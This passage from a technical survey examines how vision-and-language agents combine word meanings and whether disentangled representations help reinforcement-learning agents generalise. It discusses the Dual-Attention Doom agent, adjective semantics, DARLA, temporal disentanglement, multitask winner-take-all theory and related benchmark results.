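| System with database | no | 28.6% | 34.9% |
| Earlier system | yes | 30.2% | 49.2% |
| Program that knows the demonstrated route | – | 95.2% | 98.4% |

On the real drone, the system with the database succeeded on 18 flights and the earlier system on 19, although the earlier system had encountered the new objects hundreds of times in training. People who rated the flights preferred the system with the database, and 47% of the time they gave it good scores for reaching the goal. In simulation, however, training on the new objects gave the earlier system a clear lead.

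The 3.2% is a poor baseline because a drone that ignored both the camera and the instruction did better. According to Blukis and colleagues, the earlier system often kept exploring without locating its goal with confidence. The improvement from 12.7% to 28.6% is a better measure of the database's contribution.

Most failures probably had causes other than misidentified objects. Blukis and colleagues watched 40 flights with new objects and judged that in 82.5% of them the system correctly identified every object mentioned. Even with objects it had seen in training, the system succeeded only 46.6% of the time in simulation. Following the whole instruction and stopping in the right place was hard in itself. This difficulty doesn't arise in the Doom room, where the agent only has to touch the correct object.

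The system needs only five photographs per object because it learned to compare objects in earlier training. For that training, Blukis and colleagues inserted 3D models of 7,441 objects into pictures of empty surroundings. The rendering software also supplied the objects' outlines, so nobody had to label them by hand. The resulting network could tell which of two new objects matched a set of photographs 92% of the time, but this fell to 73% with eight candidates and 63% with 15. The full system also compares phrases, and its performance dropped less as objects were added. When the database grew to 71 objects, its success rate in simulation fell only from 28.2% to 27.2%.

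Detectors trained on large collections of captioned pictures can now find many everyday objects by name, so a robot may not need photographs to find "a lamp", though it may still need them to find one particular lamp or an object whose name only its owner uses.

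## How a new word combines with known ones

To find a red pillar, the Dual-Attention agent adds its "red" and "pillar" channels cell by cell. This rule is fixed, so it applies immediately to any new channel. It worked for red torches and green pillars in the Doom room. But addition is a crude way to combine meanings. It can fail even for colours if the channels' values are uneven, and it is less clear what the agent should add for words such as "tall", "smallest" and "not".

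### Adding scores or multiplying them

Suppose that channel values range from 0 to 1. If a red pillar scores more than 0.5 on both words, its sum exceeds 1, so it beats any object that matches only one word and scores 0 on the other. With lower scores, it may lose:

| What is in view | "red" | "pillar" | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant red pillar | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| Near red torch | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
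| Red pillar, half hidden | 1.0 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| Patch of brown wall | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

With the sum, the near torch scores higher than the distant pillar. The agent may not be able to correct this mistake, because the episode ends when it touches the torch. The product ranks these two objects correctly, but it ranks the wall above the half-hidden pillar because a single low score can make the whole product low. Multiplication therefore requires detectors that rarely miss, while addition requires detectors that still give clear scores at a distance.

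The agent's softmax multiplies the exponentials of the scores, since exp(red + pillar) = exp(red) × exp(pillar). But with channel values between 0 and 1, each factor lies between 1 and 2.72, so a low score on one word can't rule an object out. If the agent added the logarithms of the channels instead, each object's weight would be proportional to the product of its scores, and a score of 0 on any word would give it a weight of 0.

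The policy also can't tell from the sum how many words an object should match. If the instruction is "Go to the torch" and one torch is in view, its cell has 2.72 times the weight of the others. The map is the same if the instruction is "Go to the red pillar" and the only object in view that matches either word is a red torch. The policy should approach the torch in the first case and keep searching in the second, but it doesn't receive the words. This matters mainly in the hard room, where the target may be out of view. A policy that had learned to discount weak matches might do worse on one-word instructions, which could help explain why the agent with detectors reached "the pillar" less often in that room than "the red pillar". But its even lower score for "the tall/short pillar" doesn't fit this explanation.

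### Detectors with a different scale

If a detector's scale is too small or too large, the wrong object can get the highest sum. Suppose the learned "red" channel runs from 0 to 1 and the pillar detector from 0 to k. A distant red pillar reaches 80% of the maximum on both. A near red torch reaches the maximum on "red" and 0 on the pillar detector, and a near green pillar does the reverse.

| Detector's maximum, k | Red pillar | Red torch | Green pillar | Highest sum |
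|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 1.0 | 0.1 | Red torch |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Red pillar |
| 5 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 5.0 | Green pillar |

The red pillar wins only if k is between 0.25 and 4. If the detector's values are too small, the agent effectively ignores "pillar", and if they are too large, it ignores "red". The product would choose the red pillar at any scale, because normalisation cancels a factor shared by every cell. But a detector that adds a constant to every cell would distort the product and not the sum, because the softmax cancels the constant.

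Chaplot, Lee and colleagues do not describe adjusting the detectors' values. A user could do this by running the detector on a few labelled images and rescaling its output so that its typical values on pillars and elsewhere match those of the learned channels. Rescaling would not help with a detector that is confident only at close range.

Another approach is to learn how much each word should count. In the method of Liu and Cao (2025), in *Independent Density Estimation for Compositional Generalization*, a short list of numbers describes an object, for example three for its colour and one for its shape. For each word i, a small network predicts the mean μᵢⱼ and spread σᵢⱼ of each number j. "Red" predicts the colour numbers precisely but gives almost no information about shape, and "cube" does the opposite. To interpret "red cube", the method averages the words' predictions:

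f̂ⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ μᵢⱼ

Liu and Cao derive the weights from the entropy of each prediction. For the bell curves they use, wᵢⱼ is proportional to σᵢⱼ^(−1/τ), where τ is an adjustable setting. If τ is 1 and the spread for a colour number is 0.05 given "red" and 0.5 given "cube", then "red" gets ten times the weight of "cube" for that number. The method then selects the object closest to the averaged list.

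The method chose correctly every time on combinations missing from training, such as "blue ball" and "cold apple", in two simulators, BabyAI and AI2-THOR. A small network that turned the whole phrase into one vector scored 68.8% and 57.9%. However, the method received the objects' attributes directly from the simulators, already separated. When Liu and Cao rotated a similar code of their own, accuracy fell as the angle approached 45 degrees and recovered towards 90 degrees, where each attribute again corresponds to a single number. Weighting words by certainty therefore depends on a code that represents attributes separately.

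### Adjectives that depend on the noun

Even perfectly calibrated channels may not give the right meaning. Linguists classify adjectives by how they combine with nouns. Write ⟦pillar⟧ for the set of all pillars. Potts, in *Adjectives and semantic composition*, gives these definitions for an adjective A:

- A is intersective if ⟦A N⟧ = ⟦A⟧ ∩ ⟦N⟧ for every noun N. "Red" is roughly of this kind, since the red pillars are the things that are both red and pillars.
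- A is subsective if ⟦A N⟧ ⊆ ⟦N⟧ for every noun N. This includes all intersective adjectives, but also "tall": a tall pillar is always a pillar, but how tall it must be depends on what is normal for pillars.
- A is privative if ⟦A N⟧ ∩ ⟦N⟧ = ∅ for every noun N. A fake torch, for example, is not a torch.

Adding channels approximates an intersection, so it suits "red" better than "tall", whose meaning depends on the type of object. Suppose pillars are 2 or 3 metres high and torches 1 or 1.5 metres. A "tall" channel with a cut-off of 1.2 metres marks the right torches but also every pillar. With a cut-off of 2.5 metres, it marks the right pillars but no torches. The channel can detect the type of object and apply a different cut-off to each, since it draws on the same earlier layers as the "torch" channel. But it can't have learned a cut-off for a type that was absent from training. If lamps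 are new, adding a lamp detector would therefore let the agent find a blue lamp but not necessarily a tall one.

The agent's success with "tall/short pillar" instructions in the easy room may not show that "tall" generalizes to unfamiliar objects. The auxiliary labels for "tall" mark every tall object in view, so if the training rooms contained pillars, the "tall" channel had already been trained to detect the tall ones, even though the word "pillar" was new.

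Partee's *Compositionality and coercion in semantics* suggests how a rule that looks for overlap could handle privative adjectives such as "fake", which seem impossible for it. The paper treats them as subsective: the adjective first stretches the noun's meaning, so that "torch" includes fake torches, and then selects some of the things the noun now covers. This suits image detectors, since a torch detector will mark a convincing fake anyway. Reichard argues in *Inference and Grammar* that most adjectives have both intersective and non-intersective readings, so a designer cannot simply assign each adjective to one class.

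Graded scores can also make a contradiction partly true. Fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth, commonly gives "A and B" the lower of the two degrees. If something is a torch to degree 0.5, it is then "a torch and not a torch" to degree 0.5 as well, although nothing can be both. Multiplying the scores gives 0.25, which is still wrong. Kamp and Partee (1995) argue in *Prototype theory and compositionality* that most such problems disappear with supervaluations. This method evaluates the whole phrase separately for each reasonable way of drawing a sharp boundary around "torch". Since the object is either inside or outside each boundary, the contradiction is never true. A rule that combines only the two final scores cannot reproduce this, because the scores don't show that the phrase uses the same word twice.

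Colours are less simple in photographs than in Doom, too. Misra, Gupta and Hebert (2017), in *From Red Wine to Red Tomato*, point out that the red of wine looks quite different from the red of a tomato. They trained a linear classifier for each of 115 attributes and 245 types of object. A further network took the weights of an attribute classifier and an object classifier and produced a new classifier for the pair. They compared this with simply multiplying the two classifiers' probabilities:

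| Method | New pairs of familiar words | Pairs of words new to the combining network |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.14% | 0.7% |
| Multiplying probabilities | 9.8% | 7.1% |
| Learned combination | 13.1% | 10.1% |

The figures show how often the top answer was right, among 700 pairs in the middle column and 142 in the last. They are low partly because each photograph has only one label, although several pairs may fit it. The last column comes closest to attaching a new detector, because each word had its own classifier but the combining network had not been trained on either word. Learning to combine words therefore helped even with words new to that network. Measured by average precision instead, multiplying the object classifier's score by the attribute's made the ranking slightly worse (8.8, against 9.2 for the object classifier alone). *Attributes as Operators* (Nagarajan, 2018) moves further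 from separate detectors by treating an attribute as a transformation of the object it describes.

### Superlatives

A superlative depends on the other objects in view. Suppose the instruction is "Go to the smallest blue object" and the room contains a yellow skull key, a blue torch and a larger blue pillar. If the "smallest" channel marks only the key, the smallest object overall, then adding the "blue" channel gives all three objects a score of 1. A graded channel breaks the tie: with smallness values of 1.0 for the key, 0.6 for the torch and 0.2 for the pillar, the sums are 1.0, 1.6 and 1.2, so the torch scores highest.

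Training probably produces something like this graded channel, because the image network cannot compare objects that are far apart in the image. With the filter sizes and steps that Chaplot, Lee and colleagues give, each cell of a final channel depends on a square of only 36 by 36 pixels in an image 300 pixels wide. The "smallest" channel can therefore respond only to local signs of smallness, such as the look of a skull key. The paper concludes from a picture of this channel that both agents "are able to compare the sizes of objects", but the comparison happens afterwards, in the softmax over cells. Such a channel would have no reliable value for an unfamiliar type of object, so "the smallest lamp" could fail even with a perfect lamp detector.

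When the agent looked for the smallest blue object in the example episode, the map first highlighted a yellow skull key, as expected from a sum that rewards partial matches. With the "red" detector, superlatives were also the least successful of the eight instruction forms in the easy room. The hard room adds a difficulty, since the smallest red object may be behind the agent.

### "Left of", "right of" and "not"

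A plain sum of the channels gives the wrong answer for relations and negation, even if every channel is perfect. For example, "Go to the object that is not a pillar" switches on the "pillar" channel, which draws the agent towards pillars. The "not" channel can't reverse this, because the network computes that channel from the image alone.

In 2020, Chaplot, Lee and colleagues solved this by adding small relational networks, which transform the channel of the word that the relation modifies before the agent adds up the channels. For "Go to the red object that is right of the pillar", the transformed channel marks the area to the right of the pillar, so a red object there scores 2 and a red object elsewhere scores 1. The networks learned from the same rewards, answers and auxiliary labels as the rest of the agent, with no extra labels for the relations.

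They tested this in the easy room after adding relational sentences to the data. Accuracy on test instructions rose from 48% for the original agent to 97%, and on test questions from 44% to 64%. The relational networks also accepted the detectors' grids for "red" and "pillar", which they had never received in training:

| Instruction with a new word | Success |
|---|---|
| Go to the object that is not a pillar | 91% |
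| Go to the (known object) that is left of the red object | 96% |
| Go to the red object that is right of the pillar | 95% |

These results support the modular design more strongly than the earlier ones for "red pillar", because a learned operation worked on a channel supplied from outside. The figure for "not" is hard to interpret because the paper does not give the number of pillars in the room. An agent choosing at random among five objects would succeed 80% of the time if one was a pillar, but 20% if four were.

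Chaplot, Lee and colleagues told the system which words were relational and which words each relational word modified. Using the system with ordinary speech would require a parser or a language model to supply this information.

Longer descriptions create another difficulty. Suppose the instruction is "Go to the object right of the red pillar", and a row contains, from left to right, a green pillar, a red torch, a keycard, a red pillar and armour. If the relational network transforms the "red" and "pillar" channels separately, the keycard scores 2 because it is to the right of something red and to the right of a pillar. The armour, the correct answer, also scores 2. The agent would have to identify the red pillar before applying "right of". The instructions in the table avoid this problem because they have only one descriptive word after the relation.

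### What combination requires of a representation

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, examine which representations allow networks to recognise new combinations of concepts. They set three requirements for linear classifiers that read concepts such as colour and shape from an image's representation. The classifiers must be able to represent every combination. After training on some combinations, they must classify all of them correctly. Training on a different permitted selection of combinations must not change the probabilities they assign.

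For concepts with two values each and a standard training method, they prove that the code z must then be a sum of one vector per concept:

z = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_k

Changing the value of one concept must also move the code at a right angle to the change for any other concept. Extended to the Doom room's four colours and five types, this means nine vectors are enough to build all twenty combinations. Ideal word channels fit this pattern because, at an object's position, changing the colour affects only the colour channels and changing the type affects only the type channels. The code rotated by 45 degrees, which Eastwood and Williams's measure scores at 0, fits it too. The theorem therefore supports adding concepts but does not require a separate channel for each word.

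Large pretrained networks meet these conditions only partly. Uselis and colleagues examined CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match pictures with captions, and DINO, which learns from pictures alone. Sums of concept vectors explained 40% to 60% of the variation in the relevant part of the networks' codes, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. More additive codes were correlated with better recognition of unseen combinations. The theory covers only which concepts are present, not which attribute belongs to which object.

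There is also evidence for separating attributes within the network. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 models to name all the attributes in a picture, holding back some combinations for testing. They compared a standard network with one that has a separate first layer for each attribute, and with a design that has a whole separate network for each:

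| Dataset | One shared network | Separate first layers | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects on a robot arm (MPI3D) | 42% | 54% | 71% |
| Abstract shapes (I-RAVEN) | 11% | 66% | 76% |
| Cars (Cars3D) | 34% | 44% | 47% |
| Rendered solids (CLEVR) | 25% | 54% | 54% |
| Extra parameters | – | 6% to 16% | 300% to 600% |

Separate first layers give much of the benefit with little downside, whereas all channels in the Dual-Attention agent share the first two layers. But even fully separate networks got all the attributes right in fewer than half of the new combinations of cars. These networks were separated by attribute, such as colour, rather than by word, such as "red". None of the models could properly handle attribute values that were missing from training, so a new colour would still need examples or a detector.

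A representation must also record which attributes belong to the same object. If a network adds up the concepts in a whole picture, a red torch and a green pillar give the same total as a green torch and a red pillar. The Dual-Attention agent avoids this by adding up the concepts in each cell of the picture separately, although a distant red torch and green pillar that share a cell could still be mistaken for a red pillar.

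Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, bind attributes explicitly. They represent an object by pairing each role r, such as colour, with a filler f, such as red:

O = Σⱼ rⱼ ⊗ fⱼ

The symbol ⊗ stands for a table of all the products between the numbers in r and those in f. Because the role vectors are at right angles, multiplying the table by the colour role recovers "red" without interference from the other attributes. To find a stored object by two properties at once, the method weights each object by

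(r₁ᵀ O f₁) × (r₂ᵀ O f₂)

This is a product, so a red torch gets no weight when the query is for a red pillar. But accepting two properties at once requires a larger memory. With five roles and three numbers per filler, each object takes 15 numbers. A memory that accepts one property at a time then needs 15² = 225 numbers, and one that accepts two needs 15³ = 3,375.

Their experiments test a different operation, which replaces one attribute of an object with the same attribute from another object. On held-out combinations such as red squares, the method had a lower error than ordinary attention and a simple residual network. It kept this advantage when they added a term that mixed shape with colour, a simplified version of the red-wine problem. But they supplied the attributes by hand instead of extracting them from images, and compared only single layers.

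## Whether disentanglement is what makes agents generalise

Chaplot, Lee and colleagues separate concepts by design, with one channel per word. Other researchers have used training objectives that encourage a network to separate factors by itself, and several report that the resulting agents cope better with unfamiliar colours, backgrounds or combinations. The separation may not be the cause, because these objectives also change how much information the representation contains about each factor, how much irrelevant detail it keeps and how easily a policy can use it, any of which could explain the improvement.

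### An agent that learns to see first

The best-known evidence for disentanglement comes from *DARLA* (Higgins, Pal and colleagues, 2017). Its agent, also called DARLA, first learns to compress images into a short code, without any rewards. The researchers then freeze this part of the network and train a policy on the code by reinforcement learning. Finally, they test the policy in changed surroundings without further training.

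The compressing network is a β-VAE. It learns to reconstruct each image from its code, while training penalises the information in the code. The number β sets the size of the penalty. A high β pushes the network towards a code with a small number of independently varying units, often one per factor.

One test uses a 3D game with a pink room and a green room. The agent earns a point for collecting a can or a balloon and loses one for collecting a hat or a cake. While the policy is being trained, cakes and balloons appear in both rooms, but hats and cans appear only in the green one. The test puts hats and cans in the pink room. The compressing network was already trained on every object in both rooms, so these combinations are new only to the policy.

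For comparison, Higgins, Pal and colleagues trained a version of DARLA with the same architecture and training images but a lower β, whose units each mixed properties of the room with properties of the objects. DARLA did significantly better in the changed game. It also did better on a robot arm with new camera angles and object colours, and when the policy moved from a simulated arm to a real one. The paper reports a median improvement of 270.3% over the baselines. When the researchers varied β in the game, disentanglement and transfer had a correlation of 0.6, so disentanglement accounted for about 36% of the variation in transfer.

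On the robot arm, DARLA's code used only 8 of the 32 available units, while the entangled version used all 32, so DARLA's advantage did not come from having more information. But the comparison changed two things at once, because a high β both separates factors and discards detail. A policy that receives 8 units has fewer irrelevant details to overfit to than one that receives 32. A cleaner test would mix DARLA's 8 units by a rotation, like the 45-degree one described earlier, and train a policy on the result. That policy would have the same information in entangled form.

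In the 3D game, the β needed for disentanglement discarded so much detail that objects disappeared from the reconstructed images. Higgins, Pal and colleagues had to train the network to reproduce a second network's features instead of the pixels. They also tried letting the compressing network keep training while the policy learned. With one reinforcement learning algorithm, A3C, this made transfer significantly worse in every task, but with another, DQN, the agent still did very well. They did not explain the difference.

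### Using the order of images

Locatello and colleagues' theorem rules out finding the right factors from unordered images without further assumptions. But an agent receives its images in order, and *Temporal Disentanglement of Representations for Improved Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Dunion, McInroe and colleagues, 2022) uses this order to separate factors. While the agent learns its task, a classifier takes the codes of two observations and estimates whether the second came directly after the first. Some of the non-consecutive pairs come from different episodes, so they differ in properties that stay fixed within an episode, such as the background colour. Others come from different moments of the same episode, so they differ in properties that change as the agent acts, such as positions.

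The form of the classifier is what encourages separation. If zᵢ is the value of unit i in the first observation and zᵢ′ its value in the second, the classifier computes

y = f + Σᵢ ( |aᵢzᵢ + bᵢzᵢ′ + cᵢ| − (dᵢzᵢ + eᵢ)² )

where all the other letters are learned weights. Each term contains only one unit, so the classifier cannot use relationships between units. It works best if each unit changes over time in a way that is predictable from that unit alone.

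Dunion and colleagues added this objective to two existing methods for learning from pixels, RAD and SVEA. They trained agents on a narrow range of colours and then switched to unfamiliar ones. The table shows disentanglement scores (maximum 1) just before the switch. The last column shows CURL, which learns to match differently altered versions of the same image and has no objective for separating factors.

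| Task and method | Method alone | With temporal objective | CURL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole, RAD | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Spinning an object with a finger, RAD | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Reaching with an arm, RAD | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Swinging up a pole, SVEA | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Walking, SVEA | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Reaching with an arm, SVEA | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

The temporal objective raised the disentanglement score in all six cases and also improved performance with the new colours. But the last two columns show that a higher score does not reliably identify the agent that generalises better. In the fourth row, CURL's code was far more disentangled, yet the agent with the temporal objective recovered faster from the change of colours.

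Dunion and colleagues also tried replacing their classifier with an ordinary linear one. This version generalised better than RAD alone but not as well as the original. The original's advantage may reflect the benefit of separation, but a linear classifier is also worse at the task itself, because a weighted sum of two values cannot show whether they are close together.

The agent's performance sometimes dropped at first even when its code was well separated. Dunion and colleagues explain that the policy may still give some weight to the units for colour, although colour is irrelevant to the task, so its choices change when those units take unfamiliar values. Separation helps the policy learn to ignore colour but does not guarantee that it will.

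The method also assumes that factors vary independently, which is rarely true of what an agent sees. As a robot gets better at reaching for a cube, for example, the positions of its hand and the cube become correlated. *Conditional mutual information* offers a way to handle this, and *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies it to agents that learn from pixels. It measures how much one variable reveals about another once a third is known:

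I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

Here H is the remaining uncertainty. Suppose torches are usually red and on the left in one building, and usually blue and on the right in another. Colour and position are correlated overall, but if they vary independently within each building, knowing a torch's colour doesn't help predict its position once the building is known. An objective based on conditional mutual information need not treat this correlation as a sign of entanglement.

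### Separating what the task needs from everything else

If the trouble is that policies use irrelevant units, a designer can withhold them. In *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) split a code of 200 numbers into two halves and give the policy only one. Three objectives shape that half. It must stay the same when the researchers alter the image's colours or blend in another picture. It must allow the network to reconstruct the full code when combined with the other half of the original image's code. Together with the agent's action, it must also be enough to predict the same half at the next step.

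The agent had the highest mean score in 9 of 15 tests with changed colours or backgrounds. In the hardest version of the pole task, with videos playing in the background, it scored 725, against 544 for the best of the eight other methods with a result on this test. Much of the agent's performance came from training on altered images. On the finger task with the same kind of background, it scored 227 when trained with colour changes alone, 464 with blended pictures alone and 833 with both. When Wang and colleagues trained five of the other methods with both kinds of alteration, the best reached 596 on the pole task, which reduces the agent's lead from 33% to 22%.

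This kind of separation would be a poor fit for an agent that has to find a red torch. Training the policy's half of the code to stay the same when colours change removes the information the agent needs to identify something as red. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem for robots that navigate by the texture of the ground. The instruction determines which factors are irrelevant, so an agent that takes instructions has to keep them all and choose among them for each instruction.

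*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) includes a control for extra training that most such work lacks. Jha and colleagues start with a large pretrained network that predicts future video frames, which an agent uses to plan its actions. They re-encode each frame into four groups of numbers, based on whether the agent can influence what the numbers represent and whether it affects the reward. On ten familiar tasks, with 0 for random actions and 1 for an expert, the original network scored 0.175 and the version with four groups scored 0.199. A third version, with the same amount of extra training but no groups, scored 0.167 on half as many trials. Extra training alone therefore does not explain the gain, although Jha and colleagues did no significance tests.

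On six altered versions of these tasks, the network with groups scored 0.307 and the original scored 0.246. This comparison did not include the third version. The whole gain came from two tasks with a new background and one where the agent had to push a banana instead of a cube. The network with groups did worse on the other three, where the layout of a maze changed. In four entirely new environments, neither network did meaningfully better than random actions. Separation helped the agent ignore irrelevant changes, but it didn't help when the agent had to take a different route.

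### Separation as a by-product of many tasks

A network may also learn to separate factors because it has many tasks to solve, without an explicit objective for separating them. Johnston and Fusi argued for this in 2023. In 2025 Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel proved that learning multiple tasks can disentangle continuous factors, such as size or position, if the tasks are sufficiently varied and each depends linearly on the factors. This holds even if the input mixes the factors in a complicated way. Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein (2026), in *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning*, summarise these results and extend them to categories such as red and blue.

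The argument is short. Let z be a list with one entry per category, set to 1 if the category is present and 0 if not. Each task is a yes-or-no question, and the correct probability of "yes" is σ(w · z), where w contains the task's weights and σ is the sigmoid. Stacking the tasks gives a matrix W with one row per task. The network computes its own code ẑ from the image and answers with σ(W_out ẑ). If it answers every question perfectly, then

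σ(W_out ẑ) = σ(W z)

Because σ never gives the same output for two different inputs, it follows that W_out ẑ = W z. This is a set of linear equations for z, one per task. If W has full rank, meaning that there are at least as many independent tasks as categories, the equations have a single solution:

z = (WᵀW)⁻¹ Wᵀ W_out ẑ

The true categories are therefore weighted sums of the network's code. For instance, if colour and shape are numerical factors, one task might depend on colour + shape and another on colour − shape. A network that solves just the first task needs only a mixture of the two factors, but one that solves both must have enough information to recover colour and shape separately, by adding and subtracting the two quantities.

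So far, this guarantees only that a linear predictor can recover the factors, which is also true of the code rotated by 45 degrees. To get a separate unit for "red", Gutheil and colleagues add a winner-take-all layer, which divides the units into groups and sets the highest unit in each group to 1 and the others to 0. They prove that the code must then equal z, except for the order of the groups and of the units within them, if there is one group per factor, one unit per category, and the same number of categories for every factor.

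Real training meets these conditions only some of the time. With 30 tasks and five factors of five categories each, three of five networks solved all the tasks perfectly, and all three had the predicted code. With 20 tasks, three of five succeeded, and with fewer than 20, none did. The method also worked when the groups had more units than necessary. On pictures of coloured shapes, three of five networks separated all 29 categories and the other two separated 26 and 28, although this required an extra penalty that kept most of the output weights near zero.

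Gutheil and colleagues then trained a small classifier on a new task and tested it on pairs of categories that had not appeared together in training. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier scored 0.987 after 100 examples when given the winner-take-all code, compared with 0.917 after 4,400 examples when given the original mixed input. In another test, one irrelevant factor stayed constant during training and varied afterwards, and the classifier scored 0.999 with the winner-take-all code and 0.864 with the mixed input.

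These differences are large, but the winner-take-all code had an advantage unrelated to separation. The network that produced it had already learned 50 tasks that depended on the same factors, while the other classifier started from the raw input. A fairer comparison would be with an ordinary layer that had learned the same 50 tasks. By the argument above, that layer would also contain the factors in a linearly readable form, and it might generalise nearly as well.

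The theory also applies only to networks that receive correct probabilities for every task, not to agents that learn from rewards. It is still relevant to agents trained on dozens of instructions about the same colours and types of object. Training on both "Go to the red torch" and "Go to the red pillar" pushes a network somewhat towards making "red" readable in any context, whether or not it has a channel for the word. An ordinary agent with enough varied instructions might therefore acquire some of what the Dual-Attention agent has by design.

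### 240 representations and a robot finger

*The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* reports the most extensive test of whether disentanglement itself matters. Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) trained 240 networks, ranging from entangled to almost perfectly disentangled, and measured which properties correlated with generalisation.

A robot finger with three joints hangs above a bowl-shaped stage that holds a cube. Seven factors determine each simulated image: the three joint angles, the cube's position in two directions, its rotation and its colour. Each network compressed the images into ten numbers. Half the networks were β-VAEs, and the other half also learned from pairs of images, a weak form of supervision that encourages disentanglement. The researchers then froze the networks and trained policies on these numbers. Each policy also received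 the joint angles directly.

In the first task, the finger had to reach the cube, and in the second, it had to push the cube to a given place. Träuble and colleagues trained 20 policies per network for reaching, and 10 policies for each of 96 networks for pushing. They then repeated the training with a penalty that encouraged each policy to use few of the ten numbers, which brought the total to 11,520 policies.

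They distinguish two kinds of change. The compressing networks were trained on cubes in eight colours, but the policies on only four. In the milder test, the cube has a colour that appeared in the network's training but not the policy's, much like the hats and cans in DARLA's pink room. In the harder test, neither was trained on the change, which may be a new colour, a sphere instead of the cube, or the real robot instead of the simulation.

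For reaching, disentanglement correlated only weakly with reward in the milder test. On three common scores, including Eastwood and Williams's, the rank correlations at the end of training were between 0.12 and 0.24. In the harder test, they were close to zero. The researchers also measured informativeness, which is how accurately a small neural network could predict the seven factors from the code. Its correlations with reward in the milder test were higher, at 0.32 and 0.34.

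Disentangled codes also tended to be more informative, so Träuble and colleagues checked whether this explained the weak correlation. For each code, they estimated the reward expected from its informativeness alone, using the five codes closest to it in informativeness. They subtracted this estimate from the actual reward and correlated the remainder with disentanglement. The correlations that had been positive were now between −0.18 and 0.10. Among similarly informative codes, the more disentangled ones did not generalise better. The results for pushing were similar.

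One reply is that a policy made of ordinary neural layers can undo any mixing, so separate units should not help it. The penalty for using many numbers was meant to change this, since a policy limited to a few numbers should work better with a code that keeps position separate from colour. The penalty improved generalisation, but it did so for entangled and disentangled codes alike.

A more serious objection is that adjusting for informativeness could hide a real cause. Separating the factors might make a code easier for a small network to read, and that might make the policy generalise. Disentanglement would then work through informativeness, and the adjustment would subtract its effect. The study therefore shows that disentanglement adds nothing beyond making factors easier to predict, but training for disentanglement may still be a useful way to achieve that. Even so, it makes sense to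 measure informativeness directly when choosing a representation.

The accuracy of the small network's predictions under a similar change was an even better guide. In the harder test, it correlated at 0.8 or higher with the reward for reaching. Adding noise to the images while training the compressing network also helped, including on the real robot. Träuble and colleagues picked 50 policies by this kind of score and had the real finger reach for green and blue cubes. About 80% of the policies brought the finger within 5 centimetres of the cube, without any training on the real robot.

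When the sphere had one of the practised colours, every policy also got within 5 centimetres of it on average. The compressing networks had seen only cubes, so nothing in the code could have represented "sphere" as a separate concept. The policies succeeded because they needed only the object's position, as in the Doom room. But the finger never had to choose between a cube and a sphere, which it would have to do if someone named the object to touch.

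More recent work on multitask learning also achieves transfer without trying to separate factors. The agent in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* learns to predict its own next code, the next reward and whether the episode will end. On unseen tasks, it performed better at first and adapted faster than an agent that plans with a learned world model. Its performance fell significantly without the predictions. Its code may still be partly disentangled, since training on many tasks can disentangle a code.

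### How well an ordinary agent recombines words

*Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) tests an agent that follows language instructions but has no concept channels. Its image network has three convolutional layers with 64, 64 and 32 channels, and training determines what those channels represent. A recurrent network turns the instruction into a vector, which the agent appends to the image features. This is the same concatenation design that did so poorly in the hard Doom room.

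Hill and colleagues trained an agent to follow instructions such as "find a red ball" in a 3D room with two objects. They left some pairs of colour and shape out of training, though each colour and each shape appeared in other pairs. The agent chose correctly 97% of the time on the new pairs. This test is stricter than the one in the Doom room because the wrong object always shared either its colour or its shape with the right one. An agent that understood only the shape word would have to guess whenever the shapes matched, so it would score 75% if they matched half of the time.

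The agent could also combine familiar objects with familiar actions. In a second 3D room, it practised finding every object but lifting only some of them, and it could then lift the others almost perfectly. In a harder version, it practised lifting every object and placing some of them on a bed or a tray. It was then over 90% accurate at placing the objects that it had only practised lifting. Placing an object requires the agent to locate it, carry it past obstacles such as the head of the bed and lower it gently. The movements do not depend much on the object's shape, however, which makes the task easier than it would be for a real robot.

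What the agent experienced in training made a large difference. Hill and colleagues built a simpler version of both tasks in a flat grid seen from above, and for the placing task they reduced the number of objects to ten, of which the agent practised placing only three:

| Environment | New colour–shape pairs | Placing objects it had only lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Grid seen from above | 91% | 40% |
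| Grid, view centred on the agent | – | 60% |
| 3D room, first-person view | 97% | 63% |

The six-point difference in the middle column could be due to chance, since each condition had only five agents. The difference in the last column is more reliable, and most of it disappeared when the view of the grid moved with the agent. The agent then always appears in the same place in the image, so it can use the same visual pattern for "the bed is to my left" wherever it stands. The last column also shows the effect of variety, since success in the 3D room was 63% with only ten objects, well below the 90% in the earlier test.

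Being able to move around also helped the agent generalise. Hill and colleagues trained nearly the same network to say, from a single picture of two objects, whether the named one was on the left or the right. It was correct on 80% of new colour–shape pairs, while the agent that could walk up to the objects was correct on all of them. They suggest that the agent benefits from seeing each object from many distances and angles, which works like extra training data.

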